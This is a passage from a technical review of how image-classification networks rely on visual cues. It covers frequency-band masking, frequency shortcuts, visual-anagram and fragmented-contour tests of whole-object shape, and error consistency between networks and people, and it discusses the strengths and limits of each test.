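| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 85% | 91% | 0.61 (0.54–0.69) |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 89% | 93% | 0.57 (0.50–0.65) |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 80% | 86% | 0.66 (0.57–0.75) |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 83% | 89% | 0.62 (0.54–0.71) |

Depth runs from 0 at the first layer tested to 1 at the last. In most pairs, the difference starts to spread beyond the cue's position while an exchange at that position still works. The exchange stops having much effect a little past the middle of the network.

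Wang and Lu show that erasing activations at a cue's position in a late layer can make the cue seem unimportant when it has already influenced activations elsewhere. Their result doesn't undermine tests that remove a cue from the image. Despite the paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, the cue is still in the original image when they exchange the activations. Removing it from the image changed the score in every pair they kept, because they discarded the pairs in which it didn't.

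Some loss of control is unavoidable in the ViT. A standard ViT classifies an image from its class token, an extra element that gathers information from all the patches. Wang and Lu never exchange this token, so changing the patches after the last block can't affect the answer. But control is already lost by about the seventh of 12 blocks, which suggests that the class token or the other patches have absorbed most of the background's influence by then.

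The ResNet-50's result is more surprising because the model has no class token. Its final layer averages all positions and applies a linear classifier, so at the last layer $W_l$ is exactly the share of the cue's effect that comes from the exchanged positions. If lock-in lasts until that layer, at least 80% of a background's effect on the score comes from positions outside the background, mainly those over the bird.

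Wang and Lu used these measurements to correct the networks. They trained a small module that selects a layer for each image and replaces that layer's activations at the cue's position with an estimate of what they would be without the cue. Averaged over both networks, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 93.8% on the hardest combination of bird and background, and from 47.7% to 77.3% on the hardest combination in UrbanCars. The method requires the cue's location. On the hardest combinations, the best correction before lock-in gave accuracy 6 to 9 percentage points higher than the best correction after it, so the measured depth has some practical use and doesn't merely reflect the chosen threshold.

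The ViT and the ResNet-50 differ little in depth of lock-in. On both collections, the ViT's median is 0.04 lower, while the middle half of the pairs spans at least 0.15 for each network.

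## Noise in one frequency band at a time

Blur removes all of a picture's fine detail at once, so it can't show which level of detail a network depends on. Researchers test each level separately by adding noise only at that level, from broad blotches to fine grain.

### Coarse layout, fine detail and octaves

Spatial frequency measures how fast brightness changes across an image. In a photograph of a bicycle leaning against a brick wall, brightness changes slowly across the broad areas of wall and pavement, faster around the frame and wheels, and fastest across the spokes and the grain of the bricks. A pattern of ten light and ten dark stripes has a frequency of ten cycles per image. Any picture is a sum of striped patterns with different frequencies, orientations and positions, and the Fourier transform calculates how much of each the picture contains.

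An octave is a doubling of frequency, so 28 to 56 cycles per image is one octave, and so is 56 to 112. In an image 224 pixels wide, vertical stripes can't exceed 112 cycles, because each cycle needs at least one light and one dark pixel. Each cycle of a 28-cycle pattern is eight pixels wide.

### How critical-band masking works

Critical-band masking tests which frequencies an observer relies on by adding noise to one frequency band at a time. A little noise spoils recognition if it falls in a band the observer relies on, while the observer tolerates much stronger noise in other bands. Harvey Fletcher developed the test to study hearing, and later researchers used it to study how people read letters. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023), Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues used it to test 14 people and 76 networks on photographs.

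1. They converted photographs from 16 broad ImageNet categories to grey and reduced the contrast to 20%, which left room to add noise without exceeding black or white.
2. They filtered random noise into seven bands, each an octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. They added noise from one band at a time, at four strengths.
3. The observer named the category. For each band, they found the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50%.
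4. They converted this threshold to a sensitivity between 0, if even the strongest noise left accuracy above 50%, and 4, if the weakest noise was enough.
5. They fitted a bell curve to the seven sensitivities.

If $x$ numbers the bands from 0 to 6, the curve is

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The observer's band is centred at $1.75 \times 2^{\mu}$ cycles per image and is $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}$ octaves wide at half the curve's height. The curve's height, $A$, gives the peak noise sensitivity.

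### A narrow band for people and wide ones for networks

The curve for people's average results was centred at 39.6 cycles per image and was 1.00 octave wide, spanning about 28 to 56 cycles. Earlier experiments had found similarly narrow bands for letters and striped patterns. Subramanian and colleagues had expected a wider band for photographs, which contain objects and features of many sizes.

Networks differ from people mainly in the width of the band, which ranges from 2.30 to 5.98 octaves across the networks. According to the fitted curves in the paper's supplement, ResNet-50's band is centred at 39 cycles, almost the same as people's, but is about four octaves wide. It starts near 10 cycles and extends past the finest detail that most of the image can hold. Most of the other networks' bands are centred between about 24 and 56 cycles, on either side of the human centre.

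The human width of 1.00 octave is uncertain. The fitted curve has a height of about 2 at two neighbouring bands and almost 0 at the other five, and two equal values barely constrain a bell curve. A curve 1.3 octaves wide, with a lower peak, would pass within a tenth of a step of the same points. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted a curve to each person separately, the average width was 1.43 octaves, still well below the narrowest network's width.

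The test is also too coarse to separate many of the networks. It allows only five possible sensitivities per band, so ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 have the same fitted curve as each other, as do EfficientNet-B0 and DenseNet-169. The paper also gives two different bandwidths for ViT-B. In the main text it has the narrowest band of any network, at 2.30 octaves, but its curve in the supplement is 3.5 octaves wide.

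### Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Networks with narrower bands tended to have higher shape-bias scores on cue-conflict images. Band width alone explained 29% of the variation in scores between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. People had the narrowest band and the highest score, which fits the trend.

The relation between bandwidth and adversarial robustness, a network's accuracy on adversarially perturbed images, differed between two groups of networks. Networks with narrower bands were more robust among those with ordinary training, but less robust among ResNet-50s with adversarial training, which includes such images in the training set. In the ResNet-50s, the band's three properties explained 66% of the variation in robustness. This second correlation disappeared when Subramanian and colleagues used a weaker, more common attack. They think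 even light adversarial training was enough to resist that attack, which left little variation to explain.

The adversarially trained networks share an architecture and differ only in the strength of the training. Networks with stronger training had wider bands, which were further from the human band. This is reasonable evidence that adversarial training changes the band, but not that the band's width affects robustness, since the training could change both independently. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that narrowing a network's band might make it more robust, and acknowledge that further experiments are needed to establish whether the relation is causal.

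### The 50% threshold

A fixed accuracy threshold can make a weak network look sensitive to a wide band of frequencies. Suppose two networks each lose a tenth of their accuracy when noise is added in some band. A network that starts at 90% falls to 81%, while one that starts at 55% falls to 49.5%, so with a threshold of 50%, only the second counts as sensitive to that band. The problem is worst for networks with strong adversarial training, which do poorly on low-contrast images even without noise. Subramanian and colleagues had to leave out 12 of their original 88 networks because those networks scored below 50% before any noise was added.

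In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) revised the test and applied it to 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. They measured each network's accuracy relative to its accuracy without noise. They used all 50,000 validation images in every condition, instead of about 30, and all 1,000 classes instead of 16 categories.

In the revised test, the adversarially trained networks had the narrowest bands, which reversed the earlier result. Narrower bands were associated with greater adversarial robustness, although the paper's closing remark on the critical band states the opposite, which doesn't match its detailed results. The centre of the band was unrelated to any of the benchmarks. Gavrikov and Keuper ran both versions of the test on their networks, and the two sets of measurements did not correlate.

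Subramanian and colleagues had tried relative accuracy on some of their own networks and found very similar bands, so the disagreement may come from the number of classes or images instead. Either way, differences in bandwidth between networks depend on the version of the test, so they don't yet show that the networks use different strategies. Gavrikov and Keuper tested no people, so their results don't show how a revised test would change the gap between people and networks.

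Sensitivity to noise in a band may also differ from reliance on the information in it. Adding noise is like scrambling a cue in the earlier example with four models, and filtering out the band is like blanking the cue. A network may classify images well without a band but fail when the band contains misleading patterns. Subramanian and colleagues note that noise and filtering give different results for people too.

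### Training networks towards the human band

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested whether the human band makes networks robust. They changed the frequencies that networks rely on, starting with CNNs that an earlier project had trained partly to match activity in different regions of the human visual system. Those trained to match higher regions were more robust to adversarial attack.

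They measured reliance by attacking each network and calculating how the power of the successful perturbations was spread over frequencies, on the reasoning that a perturbation of limited size does most damage at the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Across the networks, the gain in robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of power between 28 and 56 cycles, and of 0.87 with the share below 3.5 cycles.

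Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on chosen bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phase of every frequency outside the band. Phase is the position of each striped pattern, so scrambling it keeps the amount of each frequency but destroys the edges and objects that the patterns form together.

Networks trained towards the human band came to rely on it more but became less robust, and stronger training reduced robustness further. Training towards both the human band and the lowest frequencies also reduced robustness. Training towards low frequencies alone improved robustness only slightly, although it changed reliance much more than matching the networks to brain activity had. The experimenters trained five networks with different seeds for each condition.

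A near-perfect correlation across networks therefore did not predict the effect of changing reliance directly. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning more brain-like representations. Their experiment doesn't fully test the suggestion about narrower bands, because they measured reliance using adversarial perturbations rather than masking noise.

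### Classes recognised from 5% of the frequencies

The frequencies that matter can also differ from class to class within one network. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for frequency shortcuts, small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a particular class. They trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and measured how much the network's error rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had raised the error most.

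For each class, the table gives the percentage of its images that the network still recognised after filtering. It also gives the percentage of images from the other nine classes that the network mislabelled as that class after the same filtering. AugMix is an augmentation that blends distorted copies of a photograph.

| Network | Accuracy, full images | Zebra | Siamese cat | Container ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
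| ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 80%, 12% | 80%, 4% | 54%, 19% |
| ResNet-18 with AugMix | 90.4% | 16%, 1% | 34%, 3% | 88%, 24% |
| ResNet-18 with stylized images | 91.6% | 6%, 0% | 98%, 55% | 6%, 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 16%, 5% | 42%, 4% | 70%, 23% |
| VGG16 | 91.2% | 6%, 5% | 66%, 4% | 70%, 42% |

The ResNet-18 trained on stylized images is about as accurate as the standard one. But when images keep only 5% of their frequencies, it recognises 6% of zebras, while the standard network recognises 80%. The remaining frequencies correspond mainly to texture for zebras and mainly to shape for the cat, which fits training on images with unreliable textures.

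Wang and colleagues treat a high second percentage as a sign of a shortcut, because the frequencies lead the network to assign even unrelated images to the class. But the network may also assign strange images to that class by default, much as ResNet-50 labels a photograph "crossword puzzle" when black squares cover it. On a separate collection of drawings, toys and other renditions, the network trained on stylized images labelled 93% of the filtered cat images and 74% of all other images "Siamese cat".

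To test whether shortcuts carry over to other architectures, Wang and colleagues gave a ViT-B the frequencies selected for the ResNet-18 trained on stylized images. The ViT-B recognised 82% of the cats and 92% of the container ships, which they take as evidence that networks can share shortcuts. The result for cats supports this, but the result for ships doesn't, because the ResNet-18 itself recognised only 6% of the ships from those frequencies. The ViT-B evidently extracted information that the ResNet-18 couldn't use.

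### A faster search on all of ImageNet

Removing one frequency at a time misses frequencies that are useful only in combination. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) tested random combinations of large blocks of frequencies, kept the best combinations for each class, and repeated the search with smaller blocks inside them. Using the 5% of frequencies selected by this search, a ResNet-18 recognised 90% of oxen, compared with 2% using those selected by the older one-at-a-time method. For airliners, the figures were 88% and 8%.

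The new search was fast enough to run on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table shows how many classes each network recognised more than half the time when given only a small share of the frequencies. CCT is a compact transformer that includes convolutions.

| Frequencies kept | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | CCT | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 22 | 33 | 142 | 54 |
| About 8% | 111 | 174 | 442 | 225 |
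| About 13% | 381 | 457 | 755 | 633 |
| About 22% | 642 | 782 | 890 | 820 |

ResNet-50 and CCT have similar accuracies on ImageNet (80.1% and 80.6%), but at the 5% threshold CCT has more than four times as many classes with shortcuts. CCT also showed the strongest tendency towards shortcuts when the researchers repeated the search twice with other random seeds. Strong shortcuts were rare in all four networks, with only one to three classes remaining at a threshold of 90%.

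The frequencies themselves vary more from search to search than these counts do. Five searches on one network trained on CIFAR-10 found different frequencies for airplanes, although the filtered images showed similar stripes at different angles. The visible pattern that the frequencies produce therefore describes a shortcut better than a list of frequencies does.

The classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, but worse on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which lack the usual textures. This supports the view that networks use these patterns in ordinary images. It doesn't explain CCT's higher count, because recognising a class from a few frequencies shows only that those frequencies are sufficient. CCT was also more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted photographs, at 58% against 49%, so its count may be higher because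 filtering affects it less.

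## Visual anagrams and fragmented contours: tests of whole-object shape

A network can classify a cue-conflict image by shape without using the object's overall form. A picture of a cat with elephant skin still contains pointed ears, eyes and the edge of a paw. A network that detects enough of these short pieces of contour can classify the image as a cat however they are arranged, and the test counts this as a shape response. Shuffling an image's tiles changes the arrangement, but it also cuts through parts and adds seams. One newer test builds two objects from the same pieces, and another breaks an outline into fragments that mean little individually.

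### Local edges without global shape

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) gave CNNs pictures in which texture was missing or misleading. The networks classified a teapot with the surface of a golf ball by its texture. They failed on outline drawings and on glass figurines that people recognise easily, but got some silhouettes right. The errors suggested that the networks used local contour features rather than the whole shape.

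To test this idea, the experimenters altered silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly. In one experiment they scrambled the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept many of the original edges. In another they kept the global shape and changed the local contours. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, summarizes the results as showing that CNNs clearly have access to local contour features but seem to have no access to global shape.

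Two years earlier, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reported in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* that CNNs trained on photographs become sensitive to small variations in shape, and also respond to properties such as whether two edges are parallel or converge. This is compatible with the later result, because a network can often detect parallel edges from a small part of the image.

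Baker and Elder (2022) cut silhouettes in half along a horizontal line, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the halves, which left nearly all of the local contour intact. Their conclusion is the paper's title, *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception* ("configural" means depending on how parts are arranged). *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) points out that this operation leaves symmetric objects unchanged, and that black-and-white silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement.

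Silhouettes also leave out the shape information inside an object. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (Baker, Cutler and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition of objects rendered with the wrong texture, with and without shading. When the outer contour was the only shape cue, people classified 87% of the objects correctly by shape, while five networks averaged 35%. Shading narrowed the gap, helping people mainly with unusual viewpoints and networks mainly with ordinary ones. The researchers take this as a sign that networks use shading as another surface cue instead of inferring a solid form from it.

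### Two objects from the same sixteen pieces

A visual anagram is a picture that shows one object when its pieces are in one order and a different object when they are in another. Doshi and colleagues made theirs with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by repeatedly predicting the noise and removing some of it. Normally a text prompt guides every prediction. For an anagram of a wolf and an elephant, each step works as follows:

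1. The model predicts the noise in the current picture, guided by a prompt for a wolf.
2. The program rearranges the picture's pieces, and the model predicts the noise again, guided by a prompt for an elephant.
3. The program moves the pieces of the second prediction back to their original places and adds the two predictions together.
4. It uses the sum to remove some noise from the picture.

If $z$ is the current picture, $\epsilon$ a noise prediction and $\Pi$ the rearrangement, the combined prediction is

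$$\epsilon_{\text{both}} = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi z)\big)$$

Each step therefore makes the picture look more like a wolf with its pieces in one order and more like an elephant with them in the other. The finished picture has 16 square pieces, each 64 pixels wide. All the prompts ask for the same black paint on a grey background, so a classifier can't use style to tell the animals apart.

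The main test has 72 pairs made from nine animals. For each animal, the experimenters took a network's highest score among the matching ImageNet classes, and the animal with the highest result counted as the answer. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

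Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two pictures in pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the animals they show, and $f$ gives the network's answer. Random guessing would get both pictures right in one pair out of 81, or 1.2%. A network that counted the pieces while ignoring their arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures and score zero, even if it was right on half of the individual pictures.

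Unlike the cue-conflict score, this score can't rise just because a network has become worse at recognising texture. But it can be low either because a network ignores the arrangement or because it has trouble with black paintings of any kind. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can classify individual anagram pictures. Reporting accuracy on individual pictures next to the score would separate the two causes, since a network that got half the pictures right independently of each other would score about 25%, while the one that tallied pieces would score zero.

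### Similar accuracy, 17 pairs or 56

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks. The highest-scoring were transformers trained either without labels, such as DINOv2, or on images paired with text, such as SigLIP and EVA-CLIP. The best of these scored nearly as high as people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score | Pairs right, of 72 |
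|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1% | 1.4% | 1 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 61.1% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 77.8% | 56 |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | – | 77.8% | 56 |

The labelled ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have nearly the same architecture and accuracy but differ by 54 points, far more than chance could produce with 72 pairs. The difference must come mostly from training or from how the experimenters obtained the answers. SigLIP learned from captioned web images, which probably include many more paintings than ImageNet does. It also answered by matching each picture to a description of the category, while the labelled ViT-B/16 used its ImageNet classes.

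Architecture can matter too. The labelled ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each absolute position in the image. Five variants that encode relative positions, or rotate their internal values according to position, scored between 38.9% and 52.8%. If the variants were otherwise trained alike, changing the position encoding more than doubled the score in the best case.

The scores barely depend on which pictures are used. When Doshi and colleagues made 1,440 new pairs and retested all 86 networks, the old and new scores correlated at 0.99. Few of the measures of cue use described so far have passed such a direct test of stability across images.

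The configural score correlates with the cue-conflict shape score at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on stylized images, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer all raise the cue-conflict score, but they had little or no effect on the configural score. When Doshi and colleagues removed the texture outside the object, the cue-conflict score rose about as much as it does with stylized training. This extends Wolff and Wolff's result from one network to 86.

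Networks with higher configural scores were more robust to noise and relied less on backgrounds. The configural score had a correlation of 0.76 with reliance on the foreground object, compared with 0.32 for the cue-conflict score. However, the highest-scoring networks also tended to have much more training data, which could independently improve all of these results.

### Distant patches in the middle layers

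Doshi and colleagues investigated the mechanism by restricting attention in DINOv2-B/14, which divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one block at a time, they let each patch receive information only from patches up to one or two steps away, or only from patches farther away. The configural score fell sharply when attention was limited to nearby patches, most of all in the middle blocks, but hardly changed when it was limited to distant ones. Restricting attention to nearby patches had less effect on the ViT-B/16 trained with labels.

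However, the first restriction removes about 95% of the connections and the second only about 5%, because at most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps. A control that kept 13 randomly chosen patches would show whether distance matters or just the number of connections. The smaller effect on the labelled ViT suggests that number isn't the whole explanation, although that network also started with a much lower score, so it had less room to fall. Two steps are also only 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so some of the "long-range" connections stay inside one piece.

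A network could also use the seams between pieces as a shortcut, because each order puts different edges side by side. BagNets can detect features at the seams but nothing wider than 33 pixels, and even the best BagNet got only four pairs right, so features that small are not enough. A feature 100 pixels wide, such as an ear formed by two neighbouring pieces, would still cover much less than the whole animal. A network that scores well must therefore combine information over more than 33 pixels, but it may not represent the complete outline.

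A third analysis compared the networks' internal representations of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, two pictures made of the same pieces were more alike than two pictures of the same animal. An effect of the animal appeared just past the middle of the network, and by the last layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, shared pieces had the larger effect through the final layer. These results partly repeat what the score shows, since a network that names both animals correctly has to separate the two pictures somewhere. The analysis also shows at which layer the change happens, and this agrees with the attention experiment.

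Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *When Models See Wholes*, then separated the position information in each patch's activations from the content information. In high-scoring networks, the layout of positions stays intact in the deeper layers, while the content at each position increasingly reflects distant parts of the image. Removing the influence of those distant parts in the middle blocks makes the score collapse. *Local to Contextually-Local Representations* describes the same kind of analysis for transformers like DINOv2.

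Another test of global structure gives partly different results. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) reports that ConvNeXts trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images become sensitive to global structure, so this sensitivity doesn't require a transformer. Further training on classification weakened it, and keeping only the strongest activations restored it. Doshi and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest activations did not improve the configural score, and they consider reconstruction insufficient on its own. The two tests evidently measure different things, although both are meant to test perception of the whole object.

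### Outlines in fragments

Contour integration is the joining of separate fragments into a continuous outline. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested it in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They used photographs of 48 everyday objects without backgrounds, four from each of 12 categories, including banana, boot, lamp and sewing machine. A program extracted the contours and placed small elements along them. The elements were either short line segments that followed the contour or directionless dots, called phosphenes. The number of elements ranged from 12% to 100% of the maximum in nine steps.

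Half of the people saw dots and half saw segments. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, and the person then chose one of the 12 categories. People saw the sparsest pictures first, so they could have learned the objects along the way. This is unlikely because ten more people, who saw only the 100% version, the complete contours and the photographs, did no better or worse.

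The experimenters tested networks in two ways. They translated a network's ImageNet answers into the 12 categories, and they trained a linear decoder on its last hidden layer, using 120 new fragmented pictures for each level. The table gives approximate accuracy for the 528 networks that other groups had trained, calculated from the curves the experimenters fitted to the results. Chance accuracy is 8.3%.

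| Observer | 12% of elements | 35% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21% | 52% | 83% |
| Networks with a trained decoder | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| Networks with their own ImageNet answers | 7% | 11% | 15% |

Nearly all the networks could classify the photographs, so their difficulty was with the fragments. Adding more elements helped people about three times as much as it helped networks with a decoder. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that takes both text and images, was an exception and came close to human accuracy without extra training.

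Lonnqvist and colleagues based most of their later analysis on the decoders, but Hermann and Lampinen's experiments showed that a decoder can recover information that a network doesn't use for its own answers. The gap between the last two rows of the table shows that many networks encode something about fragmented objects that their original classifiers can't use. The decoders had also been trained on fragments, whereas people had no such practice.

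### Segments, dots and billions of images

People recognised the objects better from segments than from dots, and so did networks on average. Lonnqvist and colleagues define integration bias as accuracy with segments minus accuracy with dots. Networks with a larger integration bias recognised the fragments more accurately and, in a sample of 50 networks, were more robust to corrupted photographs ($r = 0.67$).

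The researchers conclude that contour integration is crucial to human-like recognition. Part of the relation with accuracy follows from arithmetic, because a network near chance on both kinds of picture can't show a large difference between them. A segment also gives the direction of the contour at one point, which may help a network that never links segments together. Segments turned away from the contour would be a useful control, since they have a direction but don't line up.

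Accuracy on the fragments correlated much more strongly with the amount of training data (0.81) than with the computation per image (0.33). The family of architecture mattered less than either. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Integration bias also rose with the amount of data ($r = 0.59$), which the researchers take as evidence that networks learn contour integration from data and don't need it built in.

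The first correlation is less specific to contours than it appears, because the networks vary so widely. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained 514 of them themselves, some on only about 500 images, and a network trained on so few images will be poor at recognising anything. The largest image collections also differ from the smaller ones in content. Comparing networks of equal ImageNet accuracy would test the effect on contours more directly.

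The same group has since interpreted the data more sceptically. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) write that all 1,038 networks performed far below people on fragments. They add that networks show human-like integration only at coarse scales, in a way that seems independent of their general ability to recognise objects. That independence is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, which reported a correlation of 0.67 between integration bias and ImageNet accuracy in the sample of 50. According to both papers, a network can classify photographs very well without integrating contours as people do.

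Lonnqvist and colleagues trained several ResNet-18s on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of the same photographs. These networks became better at recognising fragments, acquired an integration bias, and had higher cue-conflict shape scores than a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. Their accuracy on colour photographs fell slightly. Training with complete contours instead of fragments had little or no effect, so exposure to unfamiliar black-and-white pictures alone can't explain the change.

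In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez study how a CNN can integrate contours as humans do. According to the Kempner Institute's account of their work, the area of the image each unit responds to has to grow gradually from layer to layer. Networks that processed only small areas until a final global stage did much worse, even though their last layers covered the whole image.

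### Training on an infant's view of the world

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast and nearly colourless images, and their vision takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this development when training models. They used published measurements to estimate how sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour sensitivity develop between birth and age 25, then degraded the training images to match a simulated age that rose during training. For contrast, they split each image into its spatial frequencies and deleted those too weak for a person of that age to detect.

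ResNet-50s were trained on 1.5 million photographs in 565 classes. The standard network was 63.0% accurate and had a cue-conflict shape score of 34%. A network trained on images degraded to simulate quickly maturing vision was 65.0% accurate and scored 70% for shape. Slower simulated development raised the shape score to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the slowest schedule reached a shape score of 90%. How the images are degraded can therefore change the shape score by 36 points between networks with the same architecture, the same training photographs and similar accuracy.

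Contrast had the largest effect. Developing contrast alone gave a shape score of 73%, compared with 41% for sharpness alone and 85% for all three together. Lu and colleagues explain that low frequencies carry an object's overall structure when they are strong but look like texture when they are weak. Presenting the same degradations in random order gave a lower shape score. Most of these scores come from one trained network per condition, but shape preference rose similarly during training with three random seeds.

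IllusionBench tests recognition of whole shapes, using scenes whose contents form a hidden figure. The network with the slowest developmental schedule identified the figure in 36.2% of the images, compared with 16.4% for the one with the quickest schedule. A standard ResNet-50 scored 8.7%, and a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images scored 14.3% despite its high cue-conflict score, so that score again failed to predict success with global shape.

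The hidden figures are large, coarse patterns, which may suit a network trained first on blurred images. Anagrams would be a harder test for it, because the coarse patterns within each piece are the same in both pictures. GPT-4o's results also suggest that success on one of these tests may not carry over to another. It came close to human accuracy on fragmented outlines but named only 15.2% of the hidden figures, which have to compete with a recognisable scene rather than appearing on an empty background as the outlines do.

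## Shared errors and shared regions among models and people

Tests with fragments, anagrams or missing textures compare classifiers on images built to isolate one cue. Researchers can also compare two classifiers without choosing a cue first, by checking whether both misclassify the same images or whether the same parts of an image affect their answers. The main evidence against distinct strategies among networks is that very different CNNs make largely the same mistakes.

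### Agreement beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency, which takes into account only whether each answer is right or wrong. The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on a share

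$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level, as a fraction of the most there could be. Statisticians call it Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Kappa is 1 if the two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same images, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often than that.

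In the earlier two-cue example, the model that uses only A and the model that uses only B agree on 82% of images. That is the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies, so kappa is 0.

| Pair of models | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A only; B only | 82% | 0 |
| A only; A with B as a fallback | 100% | 1 |
| A only; vote with a coin for ties | 91% | 0.5 |
| Two copies of the vote, each with its own coin | 91% | 0.5 |

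The second pair has perfect error consistency although only one of the models can use B. Geirhos and colleagues accept that shared errors are not sufficient evidence of a shared strategy, and compare this to two sorting programs that return the same list by different steps. They do regard shared errors as necessary, but in the last row of the table, two copies of the same model agree no better than two models with different strategies. In networks trained with different seeds, accidental differences can have the same effect as coin tosses on borderline images.

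Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain how to interpret intermediate values of kappa in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If one observer copies some of the other's outcomes and is otherwise right or wrong independently, with the same accuracy, kappa is the share of outcomes copied.

### Sixteen CNNs and ten people

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann calculated kappa for 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet and for the people who had classified the cue-conflict images, along with silhouettes and line drawings of the same objects. In all three experiments, the CNNs agreed with each other more than the people did. CNNs from the same family agreed most on average, but agreement between families was also very high. The highest value, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which belong to different families and have 121 and 18 layers.

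CNNs and people agreed only slightly more often than chance predicts on line drawings and cue-conflict images. The table lists the values for cue-conflict images, including those for CORnet-S, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the primate visual system.

| Observers compared on cue-conflict images | Kappa |
|---|---|
| People with other people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet with people | 0.080 |
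| ResNet-50 with people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S with people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S with ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the CNNs use fairly similar strategies to one another, but very different ones from people. More accurate CNNs agreed with people more on silhouettes, no more on line drawings or cue-conflict images, and less on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The photograph result is based on two people, and there were few errors to compare because they and the CNNs were all about 96% accurate.

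Part of the gap between people and CNNs comes from their different accuracies. People averaged 75% on the silhouettes and CNNs 54%. Even if people were right on every silhouette that a CNN got right, the two would disagree on 21% of the images, so kappa could be at most 0.56. Two people with equal accuracy have no such limit. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for this limit.

### More training data

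*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 kinds of altered image, with 85,120 trials from 90 people. On sketches, most of the networks made errors on the same images, whether they were CNNs or ViTs and regardless of whether they had trained with labels or on adversarial images. People formed a separate group. A few networks trained on much more data fell between the two groups, including CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and SWSL, a CNN trained on 940 million images. Some of these networks agreed more with people than with standard networks.

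The amount of data can't be the whole explanation. Noisy Student, a CNN trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall, but its errors were not much like theirs. A substantial gap remained between people and every network when results were averaged over all 17 kinds of image.

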